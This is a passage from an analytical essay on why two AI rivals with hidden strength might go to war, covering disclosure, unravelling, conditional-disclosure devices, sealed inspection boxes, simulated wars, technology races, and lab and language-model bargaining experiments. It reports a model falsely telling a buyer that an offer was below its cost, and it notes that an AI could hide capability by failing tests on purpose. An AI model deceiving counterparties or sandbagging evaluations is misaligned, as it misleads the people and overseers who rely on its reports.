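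War is nearly four times as likely in the case where fighting destroys less of the prize, but the rivals lose less on average, about 0.8 per cent of the prize compared with 2 per cent in the other case. These figures leave out the harm to everyone else. If the two systems fight by disabling power grids or hospital networks that neither of them needs, people could suffer terribly in a war that both AIs expect to do them little damage. Neither system would have a reason to take that suffering into account unless it cared about people or somebody could penalize it for the harm.

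Peace can be guaranteed when war would be ruinous for the rivals, because a fixed split satisfies every type once their combined costs pass the threshold. The costs need not fall evenly. If war would cost A nothing and B 0.5 in the worked example, a split giving A 0.75 would still keep the peace, though B would get a much smaller share because war would hurt it more.

A might prefer to gamble even when a peaceful split is available. In the running example with equal odds of a weak or strong B, an even split guarantees peace once the damage from war reaches 0.1 for each side, but A keeps making its risky final demand until the damage reaches 0.2 for each side. The prospect of ruin would also not deter an AI system that could disable its rival by surprise and escape most of the damage.

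It is hard to say which case is more realistic, since software is easy to replace but the chips and power plants that run it are not. Both sides would lose a lot in a war that destroyed data centres, especially if they were fighting over computing capacity. But an attacker that could take control of its rival's data centres without damaging them would lose very little. The size of the prize also matters, because the model measures losses as a share of it. Losing a few data centres might outweigh the gain in a dispute over one more, but it would be a small loss in a contest for control of most of the world's computing power.

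## Proving strength without giving it away

A and B go to war in the running example because a weak B can say anything a strong B can. The impossibility result in the previous section depends on the same fact, since any procedure that rewarded strong Bs would also have to reward weak Bs that copied them. Better reasoning does not change this, but if a strong B could show A evidence that a weak B could never produce, weak Bs could no longer pass as strong.

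Verifiable disclosure means revealing a fact in a way the other side can check and nobody can fake. It is the best reason to expect advanced AI to remove hidden strength as a cause of war. An AI system might be able to give its rival a copy of itself to examine, which a state cannot do with its army.

### How silence gives a weak side away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that merely having the option to offer proof can lead an informed side to reveal all the hidden facts. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains that the argument requires two conditions: the informed side can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and the other side draws conclusions from silence.

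Suppose that a strong B can prove its strength, and that A and B split the savings from avoiding war equally once A knows B's type. A strong B then offers proof, because it gets 0.6 that way and 0.5 by fighting. A weak B has no proof to offer, so A concludes that it is weak and offers 0.2, which B accepts because war is worth only 0.1 to it. War is avoided whatever A initially believed about B's strength.

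The argument also works with more types. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. If war costs each side 0.1 and they split the savings from avoiding it equally, B's share equals its chance of winning. Suppose A offers a silent B the average of what the silent types would get. If every type stayed silent, that would be 0.4, so the two strongest types would do better by proving their strength. The average would then fall to 0.3, and the type at 0.4 would offer proof as well. That would lower the average to 0.25, and the type at 0.3 would follow. Only the weakest type would stay silent, so A could infer B's strength even without proof. Economists call this process unravelling.

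AI systems seem well suited to unravelling. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that an AI agent may be able to hide a capability it has but not fake one it lacks. For example, A could ask B to break into a replica of a well-defended network. B could hide its strength by failing on purpose, but it could not break in without the necessary skill. Unravelling requires only that weak systems cannot fake strength.

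### When a strong side stays silent

Unravelling happens only if a strong B gains something from offering proof. In the running example as first set out, B gains nothing, because A's final demand leaves a strong B with 0.5 whether or not A knows its type. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who could prove how much they value a product. The seller would respond by charging that much, so the buyer has no reason to prove it.

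Ali and colleagues found that a broad class of such cases has equilibria ranging from full disclosure to none. The range narrows if we assume that people reveal the truth whenever they gain nothing by hiding it. In the buyer's case, this leaves only equilibria in which no worthwhile sale falls through. In the running example, a strong B with the same habit would keep the peace, but even a tiny loss from disclosure would outweigh this habit.

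Vague evidence can help when exact evidence does not. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, with 0.6 twice as likely as 0.4, and the two stronger types prove only that their chance is at least 0.4. If A demanded 0.7, only the 0.4 type would accept, and A would average about 0.43. A does better by demanding 0.5, which both types accept. The 0.4 type then keeps 0.5, but it would have kept only 0.3 if it had proved its exact strength.

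If A and B split the savings, a strong B gains 0.1 from proof, so it will stay silent if it would lose more than that by offering proof. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the general point that disclosure costs stop unravelling only if they outweigh the benefit. But the benefit shrinks as war becomes less destructive. If each side would lose only 0.01 by fighting, a strong B would gain 0.01 from proof, so it might stay silent to protect even a minor secret. This matters for AI rivals because, as explained earlier, some of their most important advantages lose their value when shown.

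Silence is also less revealing if some strong Bs have no proof to offer. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common theme of earlier research, that unravelling fails when others don't know how much evidence a side has and that side cannot prove it has none.

War can be more likely when only some strong systems can prove their strength than when none can. Suppose A thinks B is weak with probability 1/4. If no B could prove its strength, A would demand 0.5 and there would be peace. Now suppose 80 per cent of strong Bs can prove their strength, while the software of the rest is too tangled to inspect. Those that can prove it do so, because this raises their share from 0.5 to 0.6. Of every 100 Bs, 25 weak ones and 15 strong ones stay silent. A now thinks a silent B is probably weak and demands 0.9, so the 15 strong ones fight. The risk of war rises from zero to 15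 per cent, and it returns to zero only when every strong B can offer proof.

Clifton and colleagues gave a similar warning about AI design. They thought that perfect abilities to disclose facts and make binding promises might remove these causes of war, but that small improvements in those abilities could make matters worse.

Unravelling can also fail when different types want to pass for each other. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a result that full disclosure is guaranteed if no circle of types exists in which each would like to pass for the next. Hidden strength can create such a circle, because a weak B wants to look strong while it bargains and a strong B that plans a surprise attack wants to look weak.

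### An inspection that exposes a weak point

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which proof is possible but too dangerous to offer. Two countries are close to war over territory, and the first does not know whether the second's army is weak or strong. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places. It could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover the weak point.

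The same problem can arise in the running example. Suppose B keeps its backup copies at one of two sites. If A raids the right site, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.2. If A raids the wrong one, A loses 0.1. Guessing between the sites would lose A 0.025 on average, so A does not raid. But an inspection that proved B's strength would also show A the right site. If a strong B allowed the inspection, it would get 0.6 from the settlement and lose 0.2 in the raid, leaving it with 0.4. It does better to refuse the inspection and fight, which gives it 0.5.

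DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that advanced AI systems could face similar problems. A system that can prove its strength only by sharing its source code, or all the weights of a neural network whose parts do not separate cleanly, may also show its rival how to attack it. If B could prove its strength while keeping the site secret, ordinary unravelling would be enough.

Their solution is conditional disclosure, in which B reveals the facts only if A is bound to a stated agreement. Suppose A commits to leaving both sites alone and to giving B 0.55 if the inspection shows that B is strong and 0.15 if it shows that B is weak. Each type of B gets 0.05 more than it would by fighting. If the types are equally likely, A averages 0.65, compared with 0.6 from its final demand. A therefore has a reason to agree, which it often lacked with the mediator in the previous section.

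### What the theorem proves

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalised this to any number of sides. Each side submits a device, in effect a program that acts for it and can respond to the other sides' devices. If every device is the one the agreement calls for, the devices disclose their owners' types to each other and carry out the agreement. If one side submits a different device, the other devices disclose nothing to it and act to keep that side's payoff as low as possible.

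They proved that these devices can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each type at least as much as it could expect if the other sides set out to punish it. These outcomes include deals that waste nothing, so there is always a peaceful equilibrium in the running example. No side gains by submitting a different device, because it would then get at most what it could expect under punishment, and the agreement already gives it at least that much.

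The theorem avoids the result on secret strength because a weak B can no longer get a strong B's share by lying. A's device gives B that share only after a disclosure that a weak B cannot make. Conditional promises alone are not enough. Forges (2013) studied similar devices that could not check types, and agreements still had to ensure that no type gained by lying. Proof alone is not enough either, as the raid shows.

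The theorem does not specify which agreement the two sides should choose. A strong B's share could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and the devices work only if both sides expect the same agreement. Wasteful outcomes can also be equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that AI systems would still need some way to settle on one of many reasonable deals.

Another limitation of this theorem is that each device cooperates only with the exact devices specified in advance. A second theorem instead uses programs that simulate each other to check whether the other side will disclose its type and keep to the deal. This leads to the regress described earlier, in which each side's simulation contains the other's. To stop it, each program has a small chance of cooperating without simulating anything, and a shared random signal ensures that both programs do this at the same moment. Neither program can detect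 whether it is acting for real or inside a simulation. Otherwise, it could cooperate only when simulated.

The drawback is that cheating sometimes succeeds. If the chance of cooperating without checking is 1 per cent and the largest possible payoff is 1, a cheat can gain at most about 0.02.

### What rivals would need

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that current institutions and AI systems cannot meet. It assumes that the parties can verify each other's private information, make binding conditional commitments and observe a shared random signal.

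The random signal is the easiest to supply, because the two sides can agree on a natural source of randomness and don't need a trusted third party.

Types are harder to check. As explained earlier, tests of a model reveal only part of its owner's strength, and B may not know its own strength. The theorem also assumes that both sides started with the same beliefs about how likely each type was, which is doubtful for reasons given earlier.

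Binding commitments may be even harder, since A must keep its promise after learning B's secrets. *Conditional Recall* (2025) places this in a wider class of failures, in which parties would gain by sharing private information but cannot commit to using it only for their mutual benefit.

A sealed environment could make some of these promises unnecessary. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems put copies of themselves in one, where the copies can read all of each other's code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agreement allows. If one tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes everything inside it.

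*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar design, by Stephenson and colleagues, for business negotiations. An inventor does not want to explain an idea before being paid, but an investor wants to hear it before paying. Their AI agents therefore negotiate inside a sealed area of a computer chip. If the agents reach a deal, the system releases it as a binding agreement. Otherwise, it deletes everything they said.

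In the running example, such a box could report only that B is strong. A would never learn where B keeps its backups, so it would not have to promise to leave them alone. A would not have to commit to the split either, because if B keeps 0.55, A gets 0.45, which is better than the 0.3 it would expect from fighting a strong B. B would then have to trust the box instead of A. *Security awareness in LLM agents* notes that the guarantees hold only if the hardware and its program are secure. Superhuman rivals would be the most likely to find a flaw in either, and B would have good reason to worry about a box that A had designed.

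The report can also hurt B. If B is strong because of a flaw in A's software that A doesn't know about, A has a reason to look for flaws once it learns that B is strong. B would want its share before A had time to search.

### How a rival knows that the copy is true

A also needs to know that the copy in the box matches the real B. B could build a more trustworthy version of itself for inspection and keep the original running elsewhere. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a side must show its shared code is the code that governs its behaviour.

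The copy can prove that B has an ability even if it is not the system B normally runs. If it breaks into the replica, B has a system that can do this, because a weak B could not have built one. But the copy's promises are worthless if the original can ignore them. The copy also cannot prove that B has no other copies hidden offline, or that B isn't hiding a much stronger system.

B could let A read the code directly from the machines B uses to communicate, but those machines might also run a modified copy. A trusted third party could host both systems, if one existed. The rivals could instead build a new system together where both can watch, then move their resources to it gradually, so that neither ever has much to gain by stopping. Clifton and colleagues mention a version of this in which the rivals create a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Someone would still have to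 check that both rivals had handed over everything.

The proof can help A even if it is imperfect. If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, a strong B must be able to offer the proof more than twice as often as a weak B can fake it, the same condition that applies to the traces of strength discussed earlier. It is unclear whether greater intelligence would help the inspector or the forger more.

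### Whether these abilities would arrive in time

Clifton and colleagues gave three reasons why AGIs might still fight, even though they could be much better than humans at disclosure and commitment.

Early on, rivals may be under too much pressure to make themselves transparent. An opaque system might know how to design a more transparent successor but fall behind while doing so. Suppose the delay cut a strong B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.45. An equal split of the savings from avoiding war would then give B 0.45, less than the 0.5 it could expect by fighting at once. B would stay opaque unless A slowed down too, and A could not easily check whether B was using the time to become more transparent.

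Early systems may also lack the necessary abilities. A system might be able to start a destructive conflict before it can design a successor or examine a rival's inner workings. Clifton and colleagues thought such systems might be little better than humans at solving these problems. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that an AI system's commitments may be buried in its neural network's weights. Separately trained systems may not be able to read each other's commitments unless their developers planned for it.

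The last obstacle is limited computation, which might remain however intelligent the rivals became. Clifton and colleagues imagine AI civilisations so complex that finding out how willing one is to fight requires simulating what it would do, which takes a great deal of computation. This seems a greater obstacle to proving resolve than to proving strength, because A can test an attack on a replica without understanding why it works, but B's willingness to fight may depend on everything it values.

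The two early obstacles look more serious, because they could apply to the first AI rivals able to do great harm.

### Settling by a simulated war

The rivals could fight a simulated war, or a real one over a small part of their resources, and accept the result as binding instead of proving their strength in advance. In the running example, a strong B would win a simulated war with probability 0.6 and a weak B with probability 0.2. The winner would take the whole prize and neither side would suffer any damage, so each side's expected payoff would be 0.1 higher than in a real war. A would not need to know beforehand whether B was strong or weak.

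One objection is that rivals that know too little about each other to reach a bargain may also know too little to agree to a simulated war. The example partly supports this. If A thinks B is weak with probability 0.6, it expects 0.64 from a simulated war and 0.66 from its final demand. A prefers the demand, despite the risk of a real war, whenever it thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong.

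The Center on Long-Term Risk has a plan for cases like this. The rivals bargain as they would have anyway, and use the simulated war only if bargaining fails. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how rivals bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A would demand 0.9, a weak B would accept, and a strong B would refuse and go to the simulation. A would average 0.65 instead of 0.6, and a strong B would get 0.6 instead of 0.5.

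However, a weak B would now have a reason to refuse, since it would get 0.1 by accepting the demand and 0.2 from the simulation. A would have to lower its demand to 0.8, which would bring its average back down to 0.6. The plan works as intended only if B binds itself to respond as it would if the war were real. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises that, in general, a rival may fear that its willingness to use a safer fallback will lead others to bargain harder, so it may take part only if their demands stay the same as they would have been without the fallback. Rivals may also insist on different fallbacks.

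The loser of a simulated war may also refuse to accept the result. A strong B would lose four times out of ten and get nothing, when it could expect 0.5 from a real war, so only a binding commitment would stop it from fighting. The rivals could reduce the temptation by running 1,000 simulations and dividing the prize in proportion to the number each side won. A strong B would then win about 600 and receive about 0.6, which is more than it could expect from fighting.

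A simulation is also only as accurate as its inputs. B would have to supply its real software and attack plans, which brings back the problems of proof and exposure. A small real war avoids some of these problems, but each side could keep its best weapons hidden for a larger war later. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though it says there are important differences.

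Rivals could also replace the fight with a symbolic contest. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes "token games", in which the players make symbolic moves that match the moves in their real dispute and commit to a milder version of the result. In its example, a payoff of v in the real dispute becomes 0.6v + 2, so a payoff of −5 becomes −1. Since every payoff changes by the same formula, the players have the same incentives as before, but each result is better for everyone.

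*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) extends the idea to agreements with payments between the players. Such agreements leave all players better off regardless of their beliefs, so rivals who disagree about who would win could still sign them. But they need something to enforce the result. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* relies on commitments that outsiders can check afterwards, such as contracts a court can enforce, but AI rivals at war might have no such court.

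### When public knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Proof of strength could prevent a war and still do harm if the rivals are also racing to build a more powerful system. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to develop a dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state chooses how much of its research capability to devote to safety instead of speed. The winner deploys the technology, and the less it devoted to safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states.

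Researchers have compared races in which nobody knows either state's capability, races in which each state knows only its own, and races in which both states know both. Public knowledge makes a race safer when the states are far apart, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up and both have room to be careful. It makes a race more dangerous when they are close, because each has a strong reason to neglect safety.

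Whether public or private knowledge is safer depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. In one set of calculations, public knowledge was safer until decisiveness reached 6 and more dangerous beyond that. At 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 65 per cent of the time, and a lead of 0.5 about 95 per cent.

The danger of public knowledge about capabilities is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. Suppose a state that loses a race without a disaster gets a tenth of what the winner gets. If both states know that their capabilities differ by 0.9 or more, the leader can be completely safe. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster falls to 50 per cent if the gap is 0.45, and to 10 per cent if it is 0.09. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) had found that public knowledge could be more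 dangerous, but they assumed that the better performer always won. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the opposite holds when luck matters more.

They also found that a race is always at least as safe when neither state knows even its own capability as when each knows only its own. A state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. Similarly, in an earlier version of the running example, A and B kept the peace when neither knew B's strength.

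The model first assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's work is dangerous too, both states become less careful, because each also bears the risk of the other's carelessness. When neither state knows its capability, safety can fall by 45 per cent if the two contribute equally to the danger and the loser of a safe race again gets a tenth of the winner's payoff. This could matter for AI, since several developers may run dangerous systems before any of them wins.

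Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the model with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might have held back if the Soviet Union had proved a large lead, but it had no such lead. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, did prove a lead, but a small one. In response, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases show how the two effects might work, but they do not test the model, since they differed in many other ways.

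The states in the model cannot make agreements about safety. If AI rivals could prove their capabilities and also bind themselves to a level of safety, learning that they were closely matched would be less dangerous. The worst position may be to be able to prove their strength but not yet make promises the other can rely on.

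## What experiments and history show

The models so far show that hidden strength can lead two rational rivals to war, but they don't show how much fighting it accounts for. The main competing explanation is the commitment problem, and past wars rarely show which of the two is right. For example, Debs attributed the Pacific War of 1941–1945 to hidden strength and resolve. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used Japan's decision to start the same war to check whether a laboratory finding about commitment problems was realistic.

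### Conflict in the laboratory

Quek designed the experiments to isolate the effect of each cause. Commitment problems sharply increased how often players fought. When power was shifting between the players, private information did not significantly change how often they fought.

The running example can show why war might break out with or without a secret. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war today, but B will soon have a 90% chance of winning. A fifth of the prize's value comes before this shift and the rest after it. If A fights now, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If A waits, it will expect to lose more from war than it gains, so B can take everything that remains. Even if B gives A the whole prize until the shift, A gets only 0.2. Both would prefer an even split throughout to war, but B cannot commit to one, so A attacks.

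Suppose A does not know whether its chance of winning today is 0.4 or 0.6. War is worth either 0.3 or 0.5 to A, both more than 0.2, so A attacks either way. Quek's result therefore doesn't show that secrets are harmless when power is stable. An experiment can also fail to find a significant difference because it has too few players.

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila studied hidden strength in a game where power did not shift. Their 144 subjects, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, played in pairs for a prize of 100. Each player was secretly strong or weak. If a pair failed to agree, the prize shrank to 70. Two equal players got 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one got all 70. If players could have seen each other's strength, every pair would have had a split of the 100 at least as good for both as fighting.

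In one version, the players sent each other a message about their strength and then made demands. In the others, they privately reported their strength to a mediator (either another subject or a computer) that could propose a split or walk away.

| | Weak players who admitted weakness | Pairs that settled peacefully |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 31% / 30% | 57% / 49% |
| Human mediator | 38% / 49% | 50% / 40% |
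| Computer mediator | 57% / 64% | 55% / 46% |

(The first figure is for sessions in which half the players were strong, the second for sessions in which a third were.)

Most weak players who wrote directly to their rivals did not admit they were weak, as the theory of cheap talk predicts. Around half the pairs fought. Players could not see each other's strength in any version of the experiment, so it can't show how many of these fights came from secrecy and how many from incompatible demands.

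The computer mediator followed the best program in Hörner and colleagues' theory of mediation, which could in principle have kept the peace 87.5 per cent of the time when half the players were strong. Weak players were more honest with the mediator, but peace was no more common. The program worked only if strong players sometimes accepted an even split without knowing whether their opponent was strong or weak. If everybody was honest, a strong player offered this split faced another strong player with probability 4/7, so war was worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, the same as the split.

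Any lying upsets this balance. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, war becomes worth about 50.3 to a strong player, who should then refuse the proposal. Honest strong players in the experiment refused more than a third of these proposals. Their choice made little difference to their payoffs, but each refusal meant a conflict.

Casella and colleagues calculated that strong players should never accept the even split if they expect any lying at all. The students in their experiment accepted it nearly 60 per cent of the time, so there was more peace than perfect reasoning would have produced at the same level of honesty. This is not encouraging for superhuman rivals, because more exact reasoners would do better than the students only if they could also rely on each other to be honest.

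### Why secrets explain long wars poorly

Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information explains long wars poorly, because fighting reveals what the two sides were hiding. Suppose a war in the running example consists of many battles, and B wins each with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. If A initially thinks the two types are equally likely and B wins six of the first ten battles, A should be 98 per cent sure that B is strong. The two could then settle on a strong B's terms.

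Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell cited Fearon's later work on these wars, which found that after a few years the fighters on both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Wars between states are usually shorter. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more. Even if Powell's objection is right, private information could still help explain most wars between states and the early part of long wars.

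His second objection is that some wars came closer as uncertainty fell. In the usual models, a side that knew exactly what its rival would accept would concede it, however much it was, because conceding avoids the losses of war. Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler in the 1930s, partly because they didn't know how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident about his aims and less willing to satisfy them. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

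Powell traced such wars to large, rapid shifts in power. A side may attack before its rival grows stronger, or because striking first gives a large advantage. It may also refuse a concession that would strengthen its rival in the next dispute, as gaining Czechoslovakia would strengthen Germany.

AI rivals could easily face this last problem, because computing capacity is both a prize and a source of strength. Suppose A knows that B is strong and gives it half the disputed capacity, and B uses this to raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. B can then demand at least 0.8, leaving A with at most 0.2. A could have expected 0.3 by fighting at the start, so if most of the prize's value lies in the future, A does better to fight then, even though B has not hidden its strength.

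Powell also pointed out that peace can be expensive to maintain. Suppose A and B have even odds, and each must spend the equivalent of 0.15 of the prize on defence to deter the other permanently. An even split leaves each with 0.35, but war is worth 0.4 because the winner no longer needs to defend itself. Both would be better off disarming, but each would then gain by secretly keeping some weapons. This could matter for AI systems that must constantly guard their networks against each other.

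Private information can still help explain why wars last. Wars create new secrets, because each side develops weapons and plans that its opponent has not yet seen. Battles also reveal more about strength than about resolve, so each side may keep expecting the other to give up first. Even Powell thought private information was essential to explaining the 1930s, and hidden strength may well have started the Russo-Japanese War of 1904.

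Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) found a gap in the commitment account too. In that account, a declining side attacks because it cannot trust its rival's promises, but the account did not explain how destructive fighting makes those promises believable. In their own model, war is a series of battles with repeated chances to settle, but wanting peace makes it harder to reach, because a side that wants to settle as soon as possible cannot credibly threaten a long fight.

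Two AI systems might launch hundreds of small cyberattacks on each other in an hour and quickly learn each other's strength. A war caused by secrecy alone could then be short. But if one system's strength is a collection of unused software flaws, it may do best to use them all in its first attack, and the other might discover its opponent's strength only by losing.

### Whether a race between states is a good guide

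In the 2025 essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applied Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, to states racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Delaney thought either could lead a state to attack before its rival succeeded, but gave more weight to commitment problems.

The first state to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state could constrain it. Delaney put the chance of this above 50 per cent if one state succeeded alone. States normally keep their promises partly because others would otherwise ostracise them or refuse to trade with them, but these penalties would no longer matter to a state with such a lead. Its rivals might be happy to share the benefits of superintelligence, but they would have no assurance that the leader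 would do so.

This argument seems to carry over to AI rivals. An AI system that expects its opponent to outgrow it has the same reason to attack early, and there may be nobody to punish the opponent for breaking a promise. AI systems might have better ways than states do to commit themselves to an agreement, such as building a successor together, but the first AI systems may not be able to do this in time.

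Delaney's case for giving secrecy less weight applies less well to AI systems. Satellites can show data centres, and a state with spies inside its rival's leading AI project would also know a good deal about the software. But an AI rival made up of copies of one system may have no employees to recruit as spies, although an opponent might be able to break into its machines.

The ranking also depends on how large the advantage would be. One reader replied to Delaney that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10 per cent, because it would be very hard to disable another state's nuclear weapons reliably. In the example of shifting power, A attacks if its chance of winning would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If it would fall only to 0.4, war after the shift is still worth 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.22 to A. With the 0.2 that B can give up beforehand, A can get 0.42 by waiting, slightly more than the 0.4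 it would get by fighting. The commitment problem then disappears, and any remaining danger of war comes from secrets.

### Language models that bargain with secrets

In several recent experiments, language models bargained over prices while each side kept its limit secret. A seller's limit is the lowest price it can accept, and a buyer's is the highest it can pay. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 such negotiations between five models. In two-thirds of them, a deal could benefit both sides, and the models reached one in 86 to 98 per cent of those cases, depending on the model and its role.

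Perfect bargainers might well close fewer deals than the models did. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, where each side's value is equally likely to be anything in the same range, even the best procedure completes only about 56 per cent of the worthwhile trades. The comparison is loose, because the models could look up past prices and their limits came from different ranges. But the theoretical figure is low because self-interested traders hold out for better terms, so models that concede too easily can exceed it.

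*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) provides some evidence that models concede too easily. The models it tested were good at working out what the other side wanted, and they often moved their offers in that direction. But they did not reliably get anything in return, and conceding typically gained them almost nothing or left them worse off.

The strongest model that Bergemann and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, demanded more than the others and still missed fewer deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly enough to close 96 per cent of the possible deals, and kept 77 per cent of the gains. It also did best as a buyer, closing 98 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and did worst, closing 86 per cent of the possible deals and keeping 24 per cent of the gains.

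Hard bargaining harmed weaker opponents. As a buyer, o3 got sellers to accept a loss in an average of 5 per cent of negotiations where no price could suit both sides, and in 11.5 per cent when the seller was GPT-4.1.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, usually against copies of themselves, and varied how much each side knew about the other. In its price negotiations, a deal was always possible. With four messages in total, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a deal 70 per cent of the time when both sides knew a deal was possible but didn't know each other's limits, and 93 per cent of the time when they knew the exact limits. With six messages, knowing the exact limits raised the rate for xAI's Grok 4.7 from 80 per cent to 100 per cent. In these two cases, most of the missed deals were due to secrecy about limits.

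In an auction, by contrast, nine of ten models did worse with more information. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously and could not revise it. When the models knew everyone's exact limits rather than only how those limits ranked, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so bids often fell below asking prices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains with the rankings and 64 per cent with exact figures. This resembles the two players who each demand $60 out of $100 before hearing from the other. Proof of strength may not prevent a war between AI rivals that fix their demands independently.

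Some models also made false claims. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a minimum price of 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a maximum of 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer believed this and raised its offer to 26, but the seller refused again and there was no deal. One conversation does not show how common such bluffs are, and Erdogan and colleagues did not take it as proof of an intent to deceive.

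Even perfectly rational traders would usually miss a deal like this, so the failure need not come from poor reasoning. Both limits in that test could be anything from 20 to 100, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's best procedure would complete a trade only when the buyer's limit exceeded the seller's by at least 20, while the gap here was 4.2.

More capable models did not always use information more peacefully. In a third game, two agents swapped resources that they valued differently. When the agents knew only how the other side ranked the resources, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved 98 per cent of the possible gains and GPT-6 Luna achieved 69 per cent. When they knew the exact values, Sol fell to 91 per cent and Luna rose to 79 per cent. Sol used the extra detail to make more counteroffers that increased its own share but reduced the total gains. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact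 values, while Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Grok 4.3 did better.

### What these tests can say about superhuman rivals

Fearon's theory assumes perfect reasoning, so a mistake by a current model is weak evidence about superhuman rivals. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss in 8 of 90 price negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's limit, which a better reasoner would not do. Failures that result from good bargaining are more informative, because greater ability might not remove them.

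Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small open models to imitate a stronger negotiator. This roughly doubled the share of the gains that the models kept, but they closed fewer deals. Further training that rewarded results against a fixed opponent brought back the deals but lost some of the gains. A faces the same trade-off in choosing between demanding 0.5 and demanding 0.9. This does not show which way superhuman systems would lean, since that depends on what they stand to gain.

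In war, B's hidden strength changes what A gets if they fail to agree. The price tests also lack this feature, so they are closer to disputes in which only the costs of war are secret. Casella and colleagues' game would be a better test, and researchers could run it with language models of increasing ability.

Erdogan and colleagues also told each agent to maximise its own gain and set the models to a low level of reasoning. Real rivals would have their own goals, more time to think and a history with each other. Agents in these tests could not build up their forces, attack first or break a signed deal, so the tests provide little evidence about commitment problems.

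### When strength changes faster than anyone can check it

Secrecy and shifting power make each other worse. Suppose an inspection proves to A that B is weak, but each week there is a one in ten chance that B secretly makes a breakthrough and becomes strong. If they renegotiate after one week, A demands 0.9 and the risk of war is 10 per cent. If they renegotiate after four weeks, the risk is 34 per cent.

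After ten weeks, A still thinks B is more than one-third likely to be weak, so it still demands 0.9, and the risk of war is 65 per cent. The risk was 50 per cent when A had no inspection and thought the two types equally likely. In the eleventh week, A switches to the safe demand of 0.5. If breakthroughs came five times as often, a week-old inspection would leave a 50 per cent risk of war.

More frequent inspections would help, but each one could expose weak points. Conditional disclosure deals with this risk only if A keeps its promise after learning B's secrets, and A has more reason to break the promise if it has grown stronger since making it. Mediation needs commitment too. In Casella and colleagues' experiment, peace was least common with human mediators, who could not commit to walking away.

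Inspections can even start a war if they reveal that power is about to shift. Suppose B is weak now, but its research plans show that it will soon be strong, and four-fifths of the prize's value again comes after the change. Once strong, B could expect 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.38 from fighting over the remaining 0.8, so A could keep at most 0.42. Even if A takes everything before the change, it gets at most 0.2 + 0.42 = 0.62, which is less than the 0.7 it can expect from attacking at once, while B is weak.

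If A had not seen B's plans and had expected B to stay weak, it would have demanded 0.9 of the prize, and B would have accepted. B can safely show its plans only if it can commit to leaving A at least 0.5 of the prize after B becomes strong. If A takes everything before then, that commitment brings A's total to 0.7. If B can't make the commitment, it does better to hide its plans, and A has to guess what they are.
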